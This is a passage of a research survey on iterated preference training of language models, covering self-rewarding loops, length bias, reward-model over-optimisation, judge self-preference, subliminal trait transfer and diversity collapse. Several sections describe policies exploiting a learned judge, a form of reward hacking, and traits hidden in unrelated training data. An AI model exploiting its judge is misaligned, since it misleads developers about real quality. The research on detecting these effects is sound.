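*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked chosen and rejected responses in a self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B. Over the rounds, both kinds of response improved, and the model's internal representations of them became more similar. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses from every round, so that changes in the model's own judging would not affect the measurement. The gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

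A smaller gap makes the labels less reliable, as with any close pair, but the team points to a different problem: the training updates may shrink. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The direction of a DPO update is the difference between the gradients (the directions in which the weights must change to make each response more probable), and the team proves that

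$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \rVert \le C\, \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

If the two representations became identical, the update would be zero. But $C$ depends on the pair, and representations can become more similar while their difference remains far from zero. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar representations can still change a model substantially by lowering the probability of both responses. The bound therefore explains why such a loop might stall, but not why it might get worse.

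As a remedy, the team takes the rejected response from the past and the chosen one from the future:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring response from either model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
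4. If the current model scores one of these above the chosen response, it takes that response's place. DPO on the revised pairs then trains the current model a second time, from where it stood before step 3.

Two rounds of this procedure raised Llama 3.1 8B to a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The team gave ordinary self-rewarding four rounds because each round of the new method trains two models. Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard with the new method, compared with 21.5 for ordinary self-rewarding.

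This remedy turns many same-model pairs back into cross-model pairs, since an older checkpoint often writes the rejected response and a newer one writes the chosen response. Which checkpoint wrote a response then partly predicts its label, which in earlier experiments encouraged the policy to learn style instead of quality. Here the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses evidently mattered more, perhaps because the checkpoints all come from one training run and write in a similar style.

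The same experiments included a loop that fine-tuned the model on its own highest-rated answers, without using rejected responses. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% at the start to 9.6% in the second round, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth, so selecting the best answers is evidently not enough to guarantee improvement.

### Measured gains from round to round

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, ran three rounds on the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. They split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, used a new part in each round, and picked the best and worst responses with a reward model. They also trained the same model in a single round on all the prompts. The table compares DPO, SimPO and their own method, POWER-DL, which reduces the influence of labels on responses that the data covers poorly. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

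| Method and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One round, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| DPO, Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| SimPO, Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 26.8 |
| POWER-DL, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.4 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
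| POWER-DL, Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 34.4 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 41.5 |

With DPO, the gains on AlpacaEval in successive rounds were 6.6, 2.1 and 0.2 points, and the last is probably too small to count as an improvement. POWER-DL gained more in the third round than in the second, so the loss function also affects how soon scores level off.

The last column is more surprising, because on AlpacaEval all three methods did better with one round on all the prompts than with three rounds on a third of them each. On Arena-Hard, three rounds did better, clearly for SimPO but by less than a point for the other two methods. Each round also brought new prompts, so the rise in scores from round to round doesn't show that repetition itself helped. The training settings may have suited the single round better, but an experiment on repeated rounds still needs this comparison, because without it a curve that rises and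 flattens is easy to misread.

### What the separate judge contributes

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence in favour of looping. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. They used a larger reward model as the true standard of quality. It labelled the original pairs and scored the final responses, but took no part in the loop. The loop's judge was another copy of Pythia, trained as a reward model on those labels.

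Each round used a third of the prompts and compared the best and worst of eight responses. The table gives the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset. The team repeated the experiment after reversing some of the original labels at random. DP3O, the team's own method, trains on the original pairs but adds the judge's estimate of how likely each response is to win.

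| Training | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O on the original pairs | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Loop, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Loop, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Loop, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, the loop finished 9.4 points ahead of ordinary DPO, although both started from the same information. The small number of updates in the first round helps explain its weak result. A third of the prompts gives only about 24 updates, compared with about 73 for DPO on the full dataset, so the model had barely begun to change.

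Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loop's advantage to the separate reward model. A DPO model can also judge responses by comparing their log-ratios, but the reward model was better at finding the best and worst of several new responses. The team also trained both models on randomly reversed labels. Only the DPO model could memorise them, probably because the reward model's final layer reduces each response to a single number. A model that cannot memorise wrong labels has to rely more on patterns that hold across many pairs.

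DP3O uses this better judge without generating new responses, and it closes half the gap between ordinary DPO and the third round of the loop. The team describes its results as comparable to the loop's, but a gap of nearly 5 points remains. Much of that gap probably comes from the loop's fresh responses and the wider contrast between the best and worst of eight.

With 45% of the labels reversed, the loop made the model worse every round. The trained model won 24% of comparisons with the starting model after the first round and 17% after the third, while ordinary DPO stayed slightly above 50%. The loop's judge had learned from nearly random labels, and choosing the highest- and lowest-rated of eight responses probably selected many of the judge's worst errors. This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, made worse because each round starts from the model that the previous round damaged.

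### Loops that get worse without a noisy judge

The *DRIFT* experiments include loops with no judge to compare the responses. The team used conversations between real users and ChatGPT in which GPT-4 had helped identify signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction was more than twice as common. After a brief warm start on 491 pairs, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters went through two rounds with one of three methods:

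- SPIN always chose a response that had satisfied a user and rejected the model's own.
- Iterated DPO used two responses from the current model. It wrote the chosen one after seeing the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and the rejected one without either.
- DRIFT chose a response that the current model wrote after seeing the complaint, and rejected the response that had caused it.

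The table shows plain win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the warm start, the first round and the second.

| Method and number of examples | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN, about 4,000 | 42.7 → 26.2 → 20.6 | 40.3 → 25.5 → 18.6 |
| Iterated DPO, about 4,000 | 42.7 → 41.6 → 41.2 | 40.3 → 37.1 → 48.3 |
| Iterated DPO, about 11,000 | 42.7 → 40.4 → 35.8 | 40.3 → 38.1 → 32.9 |
| DRIFT, about 11,000 | 42.7 → 43.9 → 46.6 | 40.3 → 48.6 → 45.3 |

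SPIN's decline fits the earlier evidence against always preferring another model's response to the policy's own. DRIFT instead prefers the policy's own response, which also helped in He and colleagues' experiment.

The 14-billion-parameter model trained with DRIFT lost 3.3 points on AlpacaEval in the second round, although the team reports steady improvement. Its score on WildBench, a test built from difficult requests by real users, rose in both rounds, from 54.9 to 57.3 and then 58.3. Iterated DPO is even less predictable. With the larger model, the second round raised the score by 11 points when it used 4,000 examples and lowered it by 5 when it used 11,000. Real complaints can evidently keep supplying a loop with useful rejected responses, but two rounds are too few to tell how long the improvement lasts.

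## Judge errors and lost skills over successive rounds

A judge that is usually right can still spoil a training loop if its errors all favour the same feature, because each round starts from a model that already has more of that feature than the previous round's starting model.

### How a slight taste for length grows

Suppose the judge scores a response by its true quality plus a small bonus for length:

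$$\text{score} = q + c\,\ell$$

Quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are unrelated, and both are measured in standard deviations from the model's average. With $c = 0.2$, length explains less than 4% of the variation in the scores. The judge still picks the better of two random responses 94% of the time, so a developer who tested it would probably be pleased with it.

Now let the judge pick the best and worst of $N$ responses. With $E_N$ again for the expected score of the best of $N$, the chosen response is longer than average by

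$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}\,E_N$$

standard deviations, and the rejected one is shorter than average by the same amount. For five samples this is 0.23. If the model's responses average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, the chosen ones average 323 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Suppose training makes 323 tokens the new average and the spread grows in proportion. The next round's chosen responses then average 347 tokens. After five rounds the model averages 433 tokens, and after ten rounds 624, although the judge's taste has not changed at all.

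In practice, length can grow faster, because DPO trains the policy toward what distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, and the policy can end up with more of that feature than either response has. This happened with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. Growth can also level off if the judge stops rewarding length beyond some point.

### Measured growth and two remedies

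*AIPO* shows that even a single round of DPO can produce longer answers when a model trains on its own responses instead of those from other models. The team trained Mistral 7B on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, first with the dataset's responses from many models and then with Mistral's own. The same small reward model ranked the responses both times. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on its own responses averaged 2,198 characters per answer, compared with 1,623 for the other. Its plain win rate was 8.8 points higher (25.2% against 16.4%), but correcting for length removed about two thirds of that gain, leaving a 2.9-point lead in length-controlled win rate. Further rounds made the length problem worse.

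The team suspects that DPO reacts too strongly to pairs of very similar responses. The similarity between chosen and rejected responses was 0.86 (out of a maximum of 1) when Mistral wrote both, compared with 0.64 in the original dataset. Length bias is a simpler explanation that also fits. When two responses are otherwise alike, length makes up more of the difference between them, so even a judge's slight preference for longer responses decides more of the labels.

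The *AIPO* remedy changes how much each pair counts, according to how the reference policy already ranks it. Leaving out a supervised term on the chosen response, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \alpha\beta\,\delta\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive constant, and $\delta$ is the chosen response's log-probability under the reference policy minus the rejected response's. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so $\delta$ tends to be negative when the chosen response is longer, which reduces the pair's influence on the policy.

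Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, put length into the loss directly:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] + \gamma\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and the team set $\gamma$ to 0.02. If the chosen response is longer, the length term already supplies part of the margin and leaves less for the policy to learn.

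The two corrections differ greatly in strength. Ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. Suppose one response is 150 tokens longer than the other. At the average log-probability per token that *AIPO* measured for Mistral's own responses, the extra tokens lower the longer response's log-probability by about 40. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, *AIPO* gives the pair a weight of 0.45 if the longer response is chosen and 0.55 if the shorter one is. The loss of Liu and colleagues gives weights of 0.05 and 0.95 in the same two cases.

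Liu and colleagues tested their loss on OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round used no length penalty and took its pairs from an existing dataset. In the second and third rounds, the latest model wrote both responses in each pair, and a fixed reward model labelled them.

| Training | Characters per answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
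|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO, first round's data only | about 2,060 | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to four times their original length and contained meaningless repetition. The plain win rate nearly doubled between the second and third rows, while the Arena-Hard score fell. The penalty stopped the growth and gave the best length-controlled result, but one round still scored higher than three rounds on Arena-Hard.

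The penalty also did not stop the model from getting worse at maths. Its GSM8K score fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Liu and colleagues report no significant degradation on the six standard tests they ran. The average fell by only 1.2 points because gains on truthfulness and science questions offset most of the loss in maths.

*AIPO* slowed the growth in answer length on Mistral 7B but did not stop it. Its best model averaged 2,423 characters per answer and had a length-controlled win rate of 29.6%, compared with 2,736 characters and 26.4% for Snorkel's loop with ordinary DPO. On Llama 3 8B, *AIPO*'s answers averaged 1,977 characters. The team found that stronger base models generally had less trouble with length.

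### Over-optimisation against a learned judge

Overrating length is the easiest judge error to see, but a policy can exploit any feature that a judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both models.

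The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one, the true reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are unrelated to those in the DPO losses. Here, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain in true reward peaks at 1 with the best of about 150 samples and falls to 0.75 with the best of 22,000.

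Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but over-optimised just as much. Penalising drift from the starting policy worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Adding a length correction to the training loss did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

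Gao and colleagues also estimated what repeated rounds could achieve if the developer trained a new reward model on fresh human feedback each time. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds then gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain from $k$ rounds is $\beta d \log k$. If $\beta d = 1$, two rounds add 0.69, four add 1.39 and eight add 2.08, so each doubling adds the same amount. Fresh feedback does not reduce the errors that $\alpha$ captures, such as noise in the reward model's scores. The estimate also treats the labels as correct, so if human judges favored longer responses, that bias would remain after any number of rounds.

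### Retraining, pooling and restarting

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a reward model with 7 billion to stand in for people. In each round, the latest policy wrote responses for 1,000 new comparisons, and they trained a new proxy.

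Retraining on fresh responses prevented the worst failures. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's divergence from its starting point passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same divergence, even when the proxy was trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. The policy started from the same fine-tuned model in both rounds, so the improvement must have come from the new proxy.

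Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had 4,000 comparisons. A sample of 1,000 comparisons drawn from all the rounds worked only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data rather than from mixing data from different rounds.

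Combining the proxies helped less than pooling their data. With the smaller proxies, averaging several models' scores or weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model in each round, as Anthropic did in 2022, was the most reliable choice, although each round then has to relearn what the last one achieved. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but it did not match restarting and could not fix the worst runs. For Nemotron-4, Nvidia instead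 continued each RPO pass from the one before.

Wolf and colleagues report most of these results as curves, so it is hard to give a single number for the effect of each choice. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds whatever they tried. Their models are also tiny by current standards, and they trained the policy with reinforcement learning, not DPO.

More recent work puts a rough figure on the value of extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

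$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logic resembles best-of-N: $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the expected best of that many grows very slowly. Letting the policy drift further than $\log(pM)$ only invites over-optimisation.

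In the experiments, the best achievable true reward did grow about as slowly as the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ itself fitted nearly as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons would raise the gain by about 10%. The theory assumes the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, so it leaves out the extra benefit of collecting them from the newest policy. Aouad and colleagues also tested only selecting and reweighting existing samples, without training a policy.

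### How Llama 2 lost its rhymes

A model can lose a skill without exploiting the judge, simply because nothing in the training loop maintains that skill. *Llama 2* describes such a case. Up to the third version, Meta drew several answers to each prompt from only the previous version, used a reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned on the selected answers, so version 3 learned only from version 2's answers.

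The model kept improving overall, but version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta noticed this by reading the model's output, not from a benchmark. From then on, it added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but it published no figures.

Meta did not establish the cause. The reward model may have scored poems without rhymes slightly higher, perhaps because they followed the rest of the prompt more closely. Suppose 80% of the model's poems rhyme at first, and a poem that doesn't rhyme is 1.5 times as likely to be selected. If each version copies the selected poems, the share that rhyme falls to 73%, 64%, 54% and then 44%. If the fourth version instead learns from equal numbers of selected poems from all four rounds, the share recovers to 59%. Older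 samples can therefore bring back a skill that the latest model uses less often, but they do not remove any bias in the reward model, so the decline can resume.

Meta's remedy reused old responses to train the policy, whereas the pooling that Wolf and colleagues tested reused old comparisons to train the judge. A better judge would not have helped with rhymes if its new training data contained hardly any poems.

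### When the judge and the generator are related

A judge may also favour responses because of their source. The simplest form is self-preference, where a model rates its own responses too highly. In 2023 work on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the team considered the data too limited to confirm the effect.

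Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious form of bias in *Preference Leakage*, where a judge can favour a different model that learned from the judge's responses. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

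For two generators, the leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average rate it gets from both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, GPT-4o's rate is 20% above the 50% average. The final score averages this excess over the two students.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B student | Qwen2.5 14B student |
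|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The highest score, 27.9%, corresponds to win rates of about 64% from one judge and 36% from the other when the two average 50%. The effect was larger for smaller student models and grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. It also tended to be stronger when the judge and the generator were more closely related.

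The low scores in the last row could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are both fair or that they share the same bias, because the measure detects only disagreement between judges.

These figures come from supervised fine-tuning, so they do not measure the effect in a loop that trains on preference pairs, but the same mechanism should matter there. When a pair comes from two models, a judge related to one of them may choose that model's response for its style. When both responses come from the same model, a bias towards that model mostly cancels, but the judge can still choose whichever response reads more like its own writing. As the policy takes on the judge's style over several rounds, a related judge may overstate the policy's improvement when evaluating it.

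### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait to another model through unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and removed everything but the numbers from its output. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a student model with the same starting point on these sequences. Afterwards, the student named the cat as its favourite animal more often.

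The effect is less robust than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it in open models to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction made of two narrow matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

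Before training with a teacher that had a preference for wolves, Qwen2.5 7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the rate was 50.4% at LoRA rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and across the animals tested the effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. The rank 32 rate also fell to 19.9% when the test used ChatGPT's system prompt instead of the Qwen prompt from training, and to 12.9% with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in OpenAI's models too, but the LoRA explanation remains unconfirmed there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

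Nobody appears to have shown subliminal learning for preference pairs made from checkpoints of one training run. Such checkpoints do share a starting point, and some developers, including Liu and colleagues (rank 128), train with LoRA. If both responses carried the same hidden trace of a trait, it would largely cancel in the DPO loss. The risk is more plausible for cross-model pairs in which only one checkpoint has the trait and that checkpoint usually wins, because DPO would then amplify the trace as part of the difference between the responses.

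### What an outside check can catch

Outside checks are tests that do not depend on the loop's own judge. The simplest is counting tokens, which immediately shows whether responses are getting longer. A second benchmark can reveal that a policy is exploiting its judge, as Arena-Hard did for the loop without a length penalty. An answer checker catches wrong answers, but it accepts correct ones that are buried in repetition or reached through faulty reasoning.

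A judge from another model family can reveal self-preference and preference leakage if it does not have the same biases as the first judge. Human judges make different errors, though Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose responses that only appear to do what they wanted.

Lost skills are harder to catch because a developer has to test for each one. Running a fixed set of tasks after every round, and reporting each task's score separately, would have shown the fall in maths that an average concealed. It would not have shown that Llama 2 got worse at rhyming unless the tasks included poems.

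Hidden traits are even harder to detect. A filter on the training data won't flag a list of numbers as suspicious, and a test of the model's behaviour can reveal the trait only if it uses the right question and a prompt close to the one used in training.

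## Loss of variety over successive rounds and ways to preserve it

A model can keep its skills and still become repetitive. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, asked Qwen3-4B ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground. Every time it described nearly the same creature, a translucent child spirit, under names like Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith. Each answer was acceptable, so a judge that reads one response at a time would miss the repetition. This matters in a training loop because the model's responses are also the next round's data, and a response that the model no longer writes can't be chosen as the preferred one in a pair.

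### Variety in the pairs and variety in the outputs

A model trained on a varied preference dataset can still produce outputs with little variety, because variety depends on which responses win as well as on which ones enter the data. Suppose a pool of models produces responses with ten kinds of monster for each prompt, and the judge always prefers the one with a child spirit. The other nine kinds appear only in rejected responses, so DPO makes them rarer.

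The same measures work for both. Researchers take several responses to one prompt and compare them in one of these ways:

- Distinct n-grams measures wording. It is the share of word sequences, from one to five words long, that are different.
- Embedding distance measures meaning. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, so identical responses score 0.
- NoveltyBench measures content. It sorts ten responses into groups that amount to the same answer and counts the groups.
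- For maths, researchers can count the different equations in the solutions.

*AIPO* measured variety in the training data when it compared chosen and rejected responses. *ORPO* (2024) separates variety within a prompt from variety across prompts, because a model might give similar answers to quite different requests.

Measures of variety based on word overlap can miss stories that share few words but have the same plot. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve variety. Length can also distort these measures, since longer texts repeat more words. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) therefore controls for length when selecting data for variety.

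### A worked example with two styles

Suppose a model writes 60% of its responses in style A and 40% in style B. When the judge compares one of each, it prefers A 60% of the time. In each round the model writes two responses to every prompt, and the next model copies the winners. If A's share is $p$, its share in the next round is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.6 = 1.2p - 0.2p^2$$

The table shows A's share when the next model copies only the latest winners, and when it learns from other mixtures of data.

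| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest winners only | 60.0% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 73.6% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Original data and all winners so far | 60.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% | 65.1% | 66.0% | 66.8% | 100%, very slowly |
| Half latest winners, half original model | 60.0% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 64.5% | 64.6% |

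When the model trains on only the latest winners, the chance that two responses differ in style falls from 48% to 31% in five rounds. By the tenth round, style B makes up 7% of responses, though the judge still prefers it in 40% of comparisons. If the judge's preferences reflect what users want, a model that served all of them would often write in style B. Keeping the winners from every round slows the narrowing, and mixing in a fixed share of responses from the original model stops it. Keeping the winners isn't enough by itself because each new batch still favours style A.

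DPO can narrow a model much faster than copying. If 60% of comparisons favour A, the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model is $\log 1.5$. The best policy for that reward multiplies A's odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. A single round would raise A's share from 60% to 69% with $\beta = 1$, and to nearly 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. Developers usually stop training well before the policy gets that far, but the loss pushes it in that direction.

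*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which makes the model give too much weight to majority opinions. This penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, combines two terms. One penalises responses that the reference policy rarely writes, and the other rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. Soft Preference Learning, the proposed remedy, gives them separate weights, $\beta$ and $\alpha$. The best policy is then

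$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, A's share in the example ends at 61% instead of 99%. But a large $\alpha$ also leaves more probability on bad responses.

### What the theory of self-training predicts

Variety can disappear even without selection. If 1% of a model's responses are in a rare style and the next model learns from 100 random responses, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in that style, and a style that has vanished from the data can't come back. Model collapse is the gradual loss of information about the original data when models learn from model-generated data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) credit Shumailov and colleagues and another team with first showing how badly a loop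 degrades when it uses only generated data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that accumulating real and generated data avoids the collapse that comes from replacing the old data each time. Suppose 60% of responses are in style A, each round adds 1,000 random responses, and there is still no selection. If each model learns only from the newest 1,000, A's share typically ends up about 15 percentage points from 60% after 100 rounds. If each model instead learns from everything so far, including the original 1,000, the typical deviation stays at about 2 points, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

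Preference training differs from this because a judge selects the responses. Ferbach and colleagues analysed loops in which the current model $p_t$ generates $K$ samples, someone picks one according to a reward $r$, and the next model imitates the picks. With $K = 2$, their equations reproduce the two-style example. They prove that each round raises the average reward, measured as $e^r$, by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

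$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model can reach. The loop needs variation in reward to improve, but it uses up that variation until only responses with the highest reward remain and the variance is zero. In theory, responses that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. But a learned judge rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, and even a small difference is enough to eliminate the lower-scoring one.

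Data from the original model limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the original model for loops in which the selected responses make up less than $1/K$ of the data, where $K$ is the number of candidates. This threshold is half for two candidates and a fifth for five. The half-and-half row in the table, which uses two candidates, is therefore just outside the guarantee, although it settles anyway.

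They also tested the theory on a model that generates small images in ten classes, such as airplanes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

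*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of loop, showed in experiments that real images pull the model back toward the original proportions, but that a small amount is not enough when someone deliberately corrupts the selection.

Several of these assumptions fit a preference loop well. The policy writes its own candidates, a judge selects among them, and developers usually still have the original model. Others fit less well. The models in the theory imitate winners, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of losers and can move the policy toward answers unlike either. The proofs about selection assume that a model can learn any distribution exactly. Prompts also usually come from outside the loop, which protects variety across topics but not among the answers to one prompt.

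### Accuracy can rise while variety falls

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured the loss of variety in language models. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths, programming and common-sense questions. In each later round, the current model wrote 50 answers to every question, and they sorted the answers into correct and incorrect. One loop fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, another ran DPO on both sets, and a third alternated between the two methods.

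Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to 72.8% with the alternating loop, 71.0% with DPO and 68.9% with fine-tuning. Over the same rounds, its answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. Variety fell among both correct and incorrect answers, so the drop in mistakes doesn't fully explain the loss.

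The team then gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each question it had missed but a later model had answered correctly. It solved nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the loops mostly taught the model to pick correct answers it could already produce. This is weak evidence for the common-sense questions, which are multiple-choice, because 64 guesses will almost always include the right option. It is much stronger for maths, where random guessing rarely works.

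When Mistral was trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, its accuracy fell in the two loops that included fine-tuning and rose in the DPO loop. Wu and colleagues infer from a widening gap between easy and hard problems that DPO improved on the easy ones at the expense of the hard ones. But they measure the gap as a fraction of the accuracy on easy problems, so it can widen even when both improve. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the gap would widen from 75% to 80%. They suggest that the loss of variety may have caused the weaker generalisation, but they don't test this.

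### Keeping candidates from earlier rounds

One of the same researchers later helped build a loop designed to preserve variety. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, added two steps to DPO on correct and incorrect solutions:

1. The pool of candidates for each problem includes the solutions from all earlier rounds as well as the latest ones.
2. A filter removes solutions whose embeddings are far from all the others, since these are often poor. The selection then starts with a random solution and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the variety of the set.

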